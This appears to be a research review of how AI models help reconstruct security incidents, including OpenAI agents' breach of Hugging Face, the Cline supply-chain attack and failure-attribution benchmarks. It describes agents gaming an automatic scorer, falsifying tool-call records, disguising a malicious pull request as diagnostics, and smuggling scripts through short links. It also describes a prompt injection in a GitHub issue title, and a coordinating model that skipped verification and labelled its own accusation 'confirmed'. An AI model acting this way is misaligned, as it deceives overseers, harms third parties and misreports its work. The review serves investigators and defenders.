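Checking was slow because the explanations were long and hard to follow, and often did not highlight the most important findings. The underlying messages were also hard to read, because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that made little sense out of context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. They also lost track of which agent had written a piece of reasoning they quoted, which an entry identifier attached to the quotation would have prevented.

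An identifier would not have helped with the most serious documented failure by an analysis agent. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository, and described the malicious change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the action and the attacking agent may have believed that the repository's owner had too.

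The team did not find that either analysis agent had lied. A person checking the write-up against the log might have found every statement accurate and still misunderstood what the investigated agent had done. Precision and recall scores would not reflect this error either, because the report included the pull request. Wijk and colleagues worry that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about made their anecdotes too charitable about deception, and that it also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That exaggeration would make the incident look worse, so readers cannot correct for the bias by assuming that everything was a little more sinister than the summaries suggest.

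Better prompts reduced some of these problems. The investigators still believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They did not test this, and could not have tested it on the full set of transcripts because nobody could have read them all in the time available.

### What the fuller dataset changed

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the investigation |
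|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Estimated times, message categories and sweeps of every available transcript |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Main projects, a key coordinating agent and falsified records identified |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but said they would continue with the existing set if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option. On the second visit, the team traced a sample of messages to their authors and found that most of the authors were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, and the results suggested that the set held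 only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The team learned only then that agents had falsified tool-call records, that one agent had directed much of the work, and that the attack on Hugging Face had grown out of a larger effort to fool the scorer. According to Greenblatt, the team didn't have a decent understanding of many of these points until the final day.

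How OpenAI selected the first set probably explains part of this. A search for signs of an intrusion finds transcripts of the intrusion itself but misses agents working on the projects that led to it. A report written in early August could have cited only genuine entries and still been wrong about why the attack happened. A more capable analysis model would not have fixed this, because much of the evidence was missing.

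Other investigators could copy the team's test for missing evidence. The team took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The agent found 93 of the actions, and for six more messages it found the likely author but not the action. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one message apparently appears twice.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity and recorded a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 percent. The test also can't show whether transcripts are missing for an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

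Some findings in the final report still come from the smaller set, because the team had no time to repeat every analysis.

### Falsified records and gaps

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or a little over 7 percent, contain tool-call records that an agent had deliberately falsified. One small test was enough for a transcript to count, so the share of all tool-call records that are false must be far lower. The figure also doesn't apply to AI agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the team studied mainly those that used a message board where others were sharing the technique.

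The figure is also a minimum, because the sweep that found the 96 transcripts missed several cases the team knew about from other work. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small and obvious tests, and they looked for subtler ones but found none. They accept that a skillful falsification might leave nothing to find, but argue that if agents had become that skillful, some intermediate cases should have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a classifier that missed some of the obvious cases.

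The main consequence for investigators is that a tool-call record shows what the recording system received, which is normally also what happened. Yun and colleagues' rule is that a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what the tool returned, but this holds only if the agent cannot interfere with the recording. If it can, investigators need to support important actions with a record outside the agent's control, such as the victim's own logs.

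A transcript with one falsified entry can still be useful. In these cases the transcripts showed the agents' preparations, so investigators can look for the point at which an agent became able to falsify its records and treat later entries with more suspicion. The agents' reasoning also helped, because they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. Some wrote excitedly that the false output had appeared. In those passages the reasoning was a better guide to events than the record of the action, although the record is usually trusted more. An agent trying to fool a human investigator would have a reason to disguise both its reasoning and its actions.

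Missing records were a more common problem than false ones. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container (the isolated environment an agent works in) had reset and erased the recent history. The team estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after discovering the board, and some transcripts ended early. If a transcript doesn't show an action, an investigator therefore can't conclude that the agent didn't take it.

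The team also could not rule out that the message board had been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the board. The team saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

### A suspect's model as the analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, had also taken part in the incident. It accounted for about 5 percent of the activity and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last delivery. The rest of those transcripts came from an unreleased OpenAI research model. The team was therefore asking GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its own conduct and that of another OpenAI model.

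Wijk and colleagues raise this objection and largely concede it. They write that their method was not robust to deception by the analysis agents, and that reading transcripts full of collusion might have made the model more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific lies but are not confident that they would have. Greenblatt adds that the team had no strong reason to expect the model to sabotage the investigation. The team also says the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but this does not explain why it chose this particular model. The report does not discuss whether OpenAI would have let a competitor's model read the transcripts.

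The objection applies much more to findings that a behavior was rare than to message counts or digital signature checks, which anyone with the data could reproduce by rerunning a script. A behavior that the model overlooked or excused looks the same in the results as one that never happened. For example, the sweeps found that agents seldom reasoned about escaping detection by people. The misleading pull request was among the clearest exceptions, and two analysis agents played down what had happened there. OpenAI's researchers told the team that their own search for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but that search was unfinished and was run by the company under investigation.

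The evidence so far suggests shared leniency rather than sabotage. A second opinion from the same model is therefore a poor safeguard, since the reviewer in the pull request case was more lenient than the first analyst. A model from another developer would at least be less likely to miss the same problems.

### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed the team to publish only 30, and many of the excerpts in the public version are therefore paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of the method, including how the team estimated the length of resets, so outsiders cannot repeat that calculation. The team changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

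The investigators also had a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team acknowledges that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, and it could have softened the report even without pressure from OpenAI.

The team replies that the terms it secured at the outset allowed it to describe the scope and conditions of its work and to state publicly whether the redactions mattered. It states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The team took no payment apart from the credits, and it stands by its substantive claims. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them data that showed how inadequate its first selection had been. A company intent on hiding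 the facts probably would not have done that. Still, each return visit was OpenAI's choice, and without the last one the report would have missed the falsified records.

The limits on scope weaken the investigation more than the redactions do. Readers can see roughly where OpenAI removed text, but the agreed dates kept the team from examining what the agents did between 13 and 19 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's systems and were best placed to alter records. OpenAI's stated reason for the end date is that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The team saw one transcript from before 7 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. The scope also excluded activity on earlier message boards, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces back to 12 May.

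The team's report also can't serve as an audit of OpenAI's. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and verifying it was not part of their task. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the investigators' work informed its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker support than it appears.

### Whether incidents are outrunning the tools

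The investigation led Greenblatt to think that the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than the help that more capable models give investigators. He notes that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying but still could not easily explain what those agents had done. Each analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the evidence, and they may have had trouble getting useful work out of their sub-agents.

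He also lists four things that made this case easier than future ones may be. The agents reasoned in ordinary language, there were fewer of them than an incident at a company run by AI agents might involve, they were not generally much more capable than people, and the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from its tools.

Greenblatt's four points are forecasts about how conditions might get worse. One investigation cannot establish a trend, and he does not compare this one with an earlier incident. His point about scale has the most support here, because the model could reread the whole archive within hours but the investigators could not keep up with its reports. An incident ten times as large would presumably produce many more reports. His point about language also has some support, because the agents' shorthand was already hard to read out of context.

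But much of the difficulty came from circumstances a company could change. The three investigators had six days on site and no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, and the first set covered less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators' understanding improved most when they received additional transcripts, with no change to the analysis model. Better record-keeping would have given them more time to notice that the analysis agents had excused a malicious pull request, though it would not have prevented that error.

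OpenAI is more optimistic about detection. It reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved the monitor with hindsight from this same incident, so the result does not show how the monitor would perform on an unfamiliar one. Raising an alarm about a single transcript is also easier than explaining how the work of 1,200 agents fitted together. Both views could be right, and early alarms would also help investigators, because an attack stopped on its first day leaves a much shorter log.

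OpenAI could test Greenblatt's claim more directly, since it still has the transcripts. It could give a newer model the same 285 transcripts, then the full set, and count how many of the known errors recur.

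## Reconstructions from exposed servers and public traces

Wijk and colleagues could read only what OpenAI gave them. Other investigators have not needed permission, because they worked from servers that attackers left open and from traces on public websites. For example, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to ransomware affiliates, with stolen credentials and more than 8,000 AI chat messages (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*).

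Three investigations from 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare. In *Countering AI with AI*, Chen (2026) describes how Cisco Talos analyzed an attack group's exposed server. *Swarm traces* follows public links that OpenAI's agents left in July. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, used a system of AI agents called RAPTOR to investigate a compromise of the coding assistant Cline, and published the session as *Claude Code transcript* (2026).

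| Source | Scripts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Cut the evidence down to a short summary | Summarized attack tools, linked them to logs, built timelines | Checked the links against the original files |
| Swarm traces | Followed chains of links and decoded payloads | None mentioned in the account of the decoding | Found the first chains and wrote the programs |
| *Claude Code transcript* | Queried archives and merged evidence files | Collected evidence, formed and judged hypotheses, wrote the report | Questioned the finished report |

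### Cutting 15 GB to 1 MB by script

UAT-10147 is Talos's name for a Chinese-speaking group that uses AI tools to attack web servers. The group left a server open to the internet with 6,360 files on it, including target lists, exploit scripts, password lists, packet captures and execution logs. These files are messier evidence than an agent action log because people and AI tools both contributed to them and no single record lists the actions in order.

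Scripts reduced about 15 GB of data to a structured summary of about 1 MB before any of it went to a model. They listed every file and calculated its hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files and almost certainly different for any others. The list gives investigators a fixed total, so they can tell if a later step skipped something. The hashes identify exact copies and let investigators show later that nobody has altered the originals. The scripts also converted timestamps to a common format and removed repeated network indicators, so an address that appears in fifty target lists takes up one line of the summary.

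Next, the analysis scripts matched the group's exploit scripts to their output logs. An exploit script shows what the attacker was trying to do, but the target's response appears only in the log.

The scripts also separated confirmed events from unconfirmed scanner findings. A scanner may report a machine as vulnerable because of its version number or its response to a request, without having broken in. In the attacks Talos reported, the group's logs confirmed that it ran commands on 24 of 13,028 targeted machines with the hosting software CyberPanel, according to ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026). A model that counted every target as compromised would have overstated the number of victims by a factor of more than 500.

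A "confirmed" break-in can mean several things. Another exploit reached a protected interface on 19 machines, and the logs reconfirmed command execution and password changes on six of them. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which of these outcomes counts as a break-in, and the model applies that definition.

The main benefit of reducing the data from 15 GB to 1 MB is that the model can read the whole summary at once. At four bytes per token, 1 MB is about 250,000 tokens, which fits in a one-million-token context window. The full 15 GB would be nearly four billion tokens if it were all text.

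Scripts lose information too. If a rule fails to recognize a log format, the summary omits every log in that format, and removing repeated addresses also removes the record of how often the group returned to them. But a script makes the same omission on every run, and a colleague can find it by reading the rule, correct it and run the script again. A model may omit different things each time, with no rule to inspect. However, whoever writes a script has to know in advance what to keep, which is harder with an unfamiliar attacker.

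Talos researchers kept the original files and checked the model's links between tools and logs against them. This catches false links but few of the links the model missed.

### Which questions the model answered well

Talos adapted a method from researchers at the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil, which sorts tasks into four kinds of increasing complexity. Descriptive tasks establish what happened, diagnostic tasks explain why it happened, predictive tasks forecast what will happen next, and prescriptive tasks recommend what to do about it.

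The model did particularly well on descriptive and diagnostic tasks. It summarized the range of attacks, linked scripts to their logs and reconstructed timelines. It also explained why attempts had failed, for example because a login was refused or a target never made the connection that an exploit should have triggered. One of the failures it explained was the group's ten-day attempt to recover an RSA encryption key.

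People needed to review conclusions much more when they concerned the group's intent, its likely next actions, whether AI had written its files, or what to repair first, because the risk of unsupported inference was higher. This fits what Wijk and colleagues found when they asked a model about agents' motives.

The difference may be due as much to the evidence as to the model's ability. Reviewers could check a timeline against the logs, but hardly anything on the server could disprove a wrong guess about what the group wanted. They could therefore recognize good work on the first two kinds of task, but on the others they often had only their own judgment to compare with the model's.

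Talos found strong indications of AI-assisted creation in 209 files, about 3 percent of the total. It described the rest as mixed, inconclusive or potentially AI-assisted, so people did not necessarily write the other 97 percent.

Talos graded the model by separately running the analysis code the model had generated and marking each output as correct, incorrect, warning-producing or interrupted. These grades suit questions with a definite answer, such as how many machines ran a command. They are less suited to a timeline, which can omit the most important event even if every entry is correct. "Warning-producing" and "interrupted" describe how the program ran and are weak evidence of whether the finding was right.

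### Completeness and the 80,000 payloads

Swarm traces is a rare outside check on a published reconstruction. At first, OpenAI's agents could only fetch web addresses, not submit forms or send data. They got around this by writing data into the addresses. They cut a script into fragments, encoded each one and stored it behind a short link, together with the identifier of the next link. The agents created almost a million such links, which stayed public for more than two months after the attack.

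The researchers found the short links partly by luck. On 11 September, three people at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While searching services that scan web links for other traces of the agents, they found a chain of a dozen short links. The chain decoded to a Python script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. The team then scanned millions of the link shortener's addresses from the period of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 payloads in about two weeks.

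It is unclear whether the researchers used a language model for this. They say they wrote programs to follow the chains, and they don't mention a model when they explain the decoding. They may have used one to write the programs or to recognize some of the hundreds of encoding formats, but the case isn't evidence for model-assisted reconstruction. Hugging Face used a model to decode similar payloads, so it would be useful to know whether these outside researchers did so without one.

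Hugging Face told the team that it had known the agents used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links. It confirmed that the payloads matched artifacts from its own investigation and said they duplicated payloads it already had. If that is right, its reconstruction covered what the agents ran more completely than where they left copies. The public data included Hugging Face API keys, which no longer worked because the company had revoked them in July. A company that had replaced keys more selectively might have left a working one on a public website until September.

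The match supports Hugging Face's account better than the account's agreement with OpenAI does, because the outsiders collected their evidence separately from both companies. However, Hugging Face itself reported the match, within four days of hearing about the links. A script could compare 80,000 decoded payloads in that time, but nobody could compare the fragments that the team had not yet decoded and had left out of its public dataset. If somebody counted the overlap, it could also help estimate how much both investigations missed.

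The payload count and Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions measure different things. A payload is a script that the researchers reassembled from links, and an action is an entry in the recovered log. One script can produce many actions, and an agent can store a script many times without running it. The difference between the counts therefore does not show that Hugging Face missed most of the attack.

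Public traces also have large gaps. In the July intrusion, the agents' reasoning and their message board were never public, and Wijk and colleagues needed both to work out why the attack had happened. *The Great Escape*, Fetterman's (2026) analysis for Talos, therefore overstates the case, at least for that intrusion, when it describes the agents' activity as "fully traceable through public records".

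### A verification step that the model skipped

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got the personal assistant OpenClaw. Cline had been using an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) people filed on its GitHub page. The title of one issue contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package, and this attack probably led to the theft of Cline's publishing key.

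Bargury investigated with RAPTOR, which he wrote with three colleagues and which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Under its instructions, a coordinating model starts sub-agents in stages. Several collect evidence in parallel from GitHub and public archives, and another forms a hypothesis. An evidence verifier then compares every item with its original source, a checker tests the hypothesis against the verified evidence, and a last sub-agent writes the report.

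The coordinator made 16 sub-agent calls before the first report, none of them to the evidence verifier. According to the *Claude Code transcript*, the coordinator said it would go directly from forming a hypothesis to validating it, and gave no reason for skipping the step in between.

The checker rejected the first hypothesis, which was that Adnan Khan, the researcher who had reported the vulnerability to Cline, had published the package himself as a demonstration. It did so because six of the cited evidence identifiers did not exist, nine of the 11 timeline entries relied on nonexistent identifiers, and no evidence connected Khan to the accounts used in the attack. The coordinator had contributed to the mistake by presenting the demonstration by Khan as the key finding when it asked the sub-agent to form a hypothesis.

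A second version dropped the invented identifiers and gave three possible explanations. The checker could not find the newly collected evidence in the main file, so it rejected this version too. It also noted that there was no verification report.

The coordinator then merged the evidence files, found the malicious issue title and wrote a third hypothesis itself. It put "confirmed" in the file name, which in this workflow means that the checker has accepted the hypothesis. The checker never received this one, although the instructions allowed another round. The new hypothesis again blamed Khan, with high confidence, and so did the finished report. That confidence was too high, because blaming Khan depended on Khan having operated the accounts used in the attack, and the report later gave only medium confidence to that.

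A script could have prevented some of this by blocking the report until the verifier's file existed, allowing only the checker to mark a hypothesis as confirmed, and looking up every cited identifier. The lookup would have caught the first hypothesis but not the third, which cited real entries that did not support the accusation. Some entries were also poor records. The saved entry for the malicious issue lists the account that opened it as "unknown", though the archive it came from records the name.

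### What it took to correct the report

Bargury found further problems when he questioned the model. When he asked for a blog post that Khan had supposedly published on 1 January, the model replied that there was no such post and that it had mistaken a private report to Cline for one. He then asked for the source of its claim that Cline had ignored Khan's reports. The model replied that the claim came entirely from Khan's blog and that it had no independent confirmation.

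The accusation stood until Khan got in touch and explained which accounts were his. The account that had opened the malicious issue was not one of them, so the model rewrote the attribution. The list of indicators also had to change, because the first report had included an address from Khan's own testing and omitted one that the attacker had used. Anyone who searched their network with that list would have been looking for the wrong person.

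In the same session, an early sub-agent drew a conclusion that its search was too narrow to support. It examined a copy of Cline's repository and reported that it held no hidden commits (saved code changes) that could reveal the attacker's activity. The attacker had made the malicious commits in a fork, a separate copy of the project. GitHub kept them available through the original repository, where the model later recovered four of them.

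Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, gives a much more favorable impression. He writes that he had a set of indicators within five minutes and that RAPTOR "nailed it". Five minutes is believable for the first indicators, since one of the session's files dates from four minutes after the start. But at 96 minutes the main evidence file was still changing and the first report did not exist yet. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for Bargury to approve commands.

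His final report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), attributes the attack to an unknown person behind the account that opened the issue. It is much better supported than the first version, and the archive records behind its timeline are public. Yet it states with high confidence that this person published the malicious package. The session had not established this, because somebody else could have obtained the stolen key, and the final report cites no evidence that settles it. The report also lists one deleted attack script as recovered, although its text says that Bargury could not recover it. The model had recovered only the command for downloading the script.

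### Why cases do not add up to an error rate

Reports like these are good evidence that a method is feasible. Talos got useful timelines from thousands of disorganized files, and a small group of outsiders decoded payloads that a victim had needed its own logs to find. Such reports are also good evidence of how a method can fail. One session is enough to establish that a coordinating model can skip a verification step and overrule a checker, and builders of similar systems can guard against both.

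One session can't establish how often this happens. Bargury published his complete log, including the embarrassing parts, and most investigators don't, so it would be unfair to conclude that RAPTOR is less reliable than systems whose logs are unpublished.

Investigators also choose what to publish. Chen writes that the Talos report covers only the attack chains with the highest confidence and value. That is reasonable in a report for defenders, but it means the published findings are not a fair sample of what the model produced. Investigators also select which investigations to publish. Suppose a method fails in one case out of five, and investigators publish 80 percent of their successes and 20 percent of their failures. Failures would then make up only about one in 17 published cases.

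Errors that nobody notices are missing from the published record. RAPTOR's false accusation was discovered because it named a real person who could respond. If the model had blamed one anonymous account for another's actions, nobody would have written to Bargury, and the case might now look like a success. To measure an error rate, researchers need incidents with ground truth, chosen before anyone has seen how the model performs on them.

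## Controlled tests on saved agent logs

Yun and colleagues ran such a test on saved logs from a simulated bank. They chose the cases by a fixed rule that ignored how well any model had read them, and used a script to extract the correct answers from the full logs. They asked only where a value in an agent's action came from and which record the agent cited for it. These questions cover a small part of a reconstruction, but anyone can check the answers exactly, which is rarely true of findings about a real incident.

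### Sixty-four actions in a simulated bank

The logs come from AgentDojo Banking, a test environment where agents do tasks such as paying a bill and may read documents to which an attacker has added instructions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all small models. Before each tool call, an agent had to explain its action and list the inputs it was based on in a field called Basis, using short labels such as "in-3".

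The researchers started with 96 runs, half of them without an attack. From each run, the rule selected one action and one value in it, such as the account number in a transfer. The rule did not fit 32 of the runs, which left 64 cases. Two analysis models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered three questions about each case:

1. Does the value appear in the user's genuine request?
2. Which earlier external records, such as tool results, contain the value?
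3. Which of those records did the agent cite in its Basis?

The models received a packet of evidence taken from the log. In the main experiment, every packet included the tool log and the agent's explanation but not the user's request. Half also included a lookup table that translates each label into the address of a record. The models could answer that the evidence was insufficient, which was always the right answer to the first question.

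### A true answer that is only a guess

In case rcase-001, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The log stores the bill at the address act-01.result, and the Basis for the transfer is "in-3". Sonnet named the bill as the cited record with and without the lookup table.

The lookup table supports this answer because one row lists in-3 as act-01.result. Without the table, the packet shows only that the bill contains the account number and that the agent cited something called in-3. That label could also have referred to another input, such as the user's request, so Sonnet's correct answer was a guess.

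In symbols, let H be the set of earlier external records that contain the value, B the set of labels in the Basis, and m the lookup table, so that m(b) is the record that label b stands for. The answer to the third question is the set J of records that are in H and that the agent also cited:

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B}

In rcase-001, H contains only act-01.result, and m(in-3) is act-01.result, so J contains that one record. Nobody could work out J here without the lookup table, m. The table isn't needed when no earlier record contains the value, because J is then empty whatever the labels mean, or when the Basis is missing, because a model can just report that. Only 28 of the 64 cases required the table.

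Yun and colleagues scored each answer in four ways. In the table below, y is the model's answer, r is the answer according to the full log, v is the answer the packet justifies, and ⊥ means "insufficient evidence". The last two columns give Sonnet's scores for rcase-001.

| Measure | Scores 1 if | In symbols | Without lookup table | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the full record (W) | The answer matches the full log | y = r | 1 | 1 |
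| Grounded correctness (G) | The answer is exactly what the packet justifies, which may be an abstention | y = v | 0 | 1 |
| Supported definite correctness (D) | The answer is grounded and is not an abstention | y = v and y ≠ ⊥ | 0 | 1 |
| Unsupported assertion (U) | The answer is definite and goes beyond the packet | y ≠ ⊥ and y includes a claim that v does not | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting D from G gives the justified abstentions. An answer can score zero on both G and U. For example, an answer that names only one of two cited records is wrong but makes no unsupported claim.

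### What the lookup table changed

These are the results for the 28 cases that required the lookup table, with the agents' original labels:

| Model | Lookup table | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

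An ordinary accuracy score would have missed most of this change. Judged only against the full log, Sonnet was right in 22 of the 28 cases without the lookup table and 24 with it. But the packet supported none of the 22 correct answers given without the table and all 24 of those given with it. Even without the table, Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its difficulty was not with searching.

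Guesses that are right 22 times out of 26 are useful as leads, but an investigator without the full log can't tell which four are wrong. Luna's guesses were right only 12 times out of 21. The guesses may also have been unusually easy. The researchers designed an attack to make agents attribute their actions to an innocent document, but the attack text did not reach the agent in any of the 214 completed runs meant for it, and none of those runs is among the 64 cases. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the guesses would be right if somebody had tried to mislead the investigator.

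In an earlier experiment on the same cases, the models guessed more often when they had part of the relevant evidence than when they had none. With only the tool log, both models correctly abstained on the citation question every time. When the researchers added the agent's explanation without the lookup table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. The explanation also did not help the models find the value. Luna found the right records in 60 cases with the tool log alone and in 55 with the explanation added, while Sonnet found them in 64 and 63 cases, respectively.

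The researchers also replaced the labels with random strings to test whether the original spelling encouraged guessing. Without the lookup table, Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26.

Even with the lookup table and the original labels, each model answered the citation question incorrectly in 15 of the 64 cases. The two models made 58 such errors in total, including those on packets with random labels. In 26 of them the model named one record too many, and in 21 it abstained although the packet contained the answer. An investigator who obtains the missing records still has to check how the model used them.

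### A script that made no mistakes

A simple script, given the same packets as the models, was right in all 64 cases. It searched the records for the value, translated the labels if it had the lookup table, and otherwise followed fixed rules about when to abstain. Without the lookup table, it abstained on the 28 cases that required it. In the other 36, it reported that the Basis was missing or that the agent had cited no record containing the value. With the lookup table, it named cited records in 24 cases.

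The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers defined the questions so that exact matching could answer them. It still means that investigators don't need a language model for this part of the work. A model can write the narrative while a script checks every statement about which record contains a value or which record the agent cited. The script can't establish that the bill caused the agent to make the transfer.

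The script also works only if someone kept the lookup table. The table contains only labels and addresses, so a person exporting a log might easily drop it as clutter. If the original system never recorded the table, the citation question must be left unanswered.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Without the lookup table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same true but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Luna made only 12 such guesses, so an investigator who used Sonnet to check them would have seen 11 confirmed.

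Agreement between two models is strong evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If each were independently wrong in 20 percent of cases, both would be wrong in only 4 percent. But Luna and Sonnet read the same packet, which was missing a row of the lookup table, and the most natural way to fill that gap was the same for both. Their agreement showed which answer looked plausible, but not what the missing row contained.

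Disagreement is more useful because it shows which answers a person should check. Luna and Sonnet gave different answers to the citation question in 23 of the 64 cases.

### How far the banking results extend

All 64 cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and the logs are short. The researchers capped the models' input at 16,384 tokens, so the models never had to split or summarize a log. The researchers also removed lookup tables deliberately, so real logs may lack them more or less often than these packets do.

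Both models ran with reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before answering might notice the missing link and abstain more often, but the researchers did not test this. Each model answered each question once per packet, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When the researchers weighted the 13 tasks equally, the lookup table raised grounded correctness on the citation question by 32 percentage points for Sonnet (95 percent interval: 15 to 51) and 14 points for Luna (0.3 to 30). Luna's true gain could therefore be close to zero.

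No human investigators took part, so nobody knows how many of the models' unsupported answers a reviewer would have caught. People might also make the same guesses, especially when tired.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Each banking question concerns one action. In tests of failure attribution, a model reads the log of a whole failed run and has to identify the agent and step that caused the failure. These tests come from software debugging, and the failures are mostly wrong answers to ordinary tasks. But an investigator faces a similar problem when looking for the action that made a break-in possible.

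*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first large test, Who&When, built from 184 logs of failed runs. The goal is to find the earliest decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the logs. GPT-4o identified the right agent in at most 53.5 percent of cases and, with a different method, the right step in at most 14.2 percent. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time usually worked better for finding the step. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero with every method.

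*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the harder task of finding and classifying every error in a log. The 148 logs contained 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 11 percent. Some logs were several million tokens long, and three of the eight models could not process the full logs of the programming tasks.

Results on Who&When have improved a great deal since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores. Its procedure used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July, and identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 percent. Most of the gain on the exact step came from the procedure. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found the right step in only 17.9 percent of cases.

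DeFA first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and asks the model to choose the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent left out a film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error. For long logs, DeFA gives the model one segment in full and summaries of the others, which preserves some of the context that splitting a log loses.

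DeFA's advantage shrinks if an approximate location is enough. It came within three steps of the error in 71.7 percent of cases, compared with 68.5 percent for a single reading of the whole log. Most of the Who&When logs have ten steps or fewer, so coming within three steps is much easier than it would be in a log with thousands of actions.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on the difference between introducing an error and passing it on. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. BLADE checks how each agent used what it received. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the exact step where the error was introduced 2 to 11 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole log. Knowing which steps depended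 on which gave mixed results until the researchers added these checks. Security investigators need to make the same distinction when one agent steals a key and others also use it.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Scores are much higher on a newer test, Who&When Pro. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026), which also uses the test. The step that caused each failure is therefore known without relying on human judgment. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a small statistical program on the wording of such logs, and it found the exact step in 90.9 percent of 6,257 runs. The same method did far worse on failures that occurred naturally, even though they retrained it for each test.

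| Test | Origin of the failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Planted | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Planted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| CatchBench, 126 runs from Who&When | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |

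Run length explains part of the difference. Who&When Pro runs average about six records and TraceElephant runs about 27, so there are fewer wrong steps to choose from in Who&When Pro. But CatchBench runs average only nine steps, and the score there is still less than half the score on planted errors.

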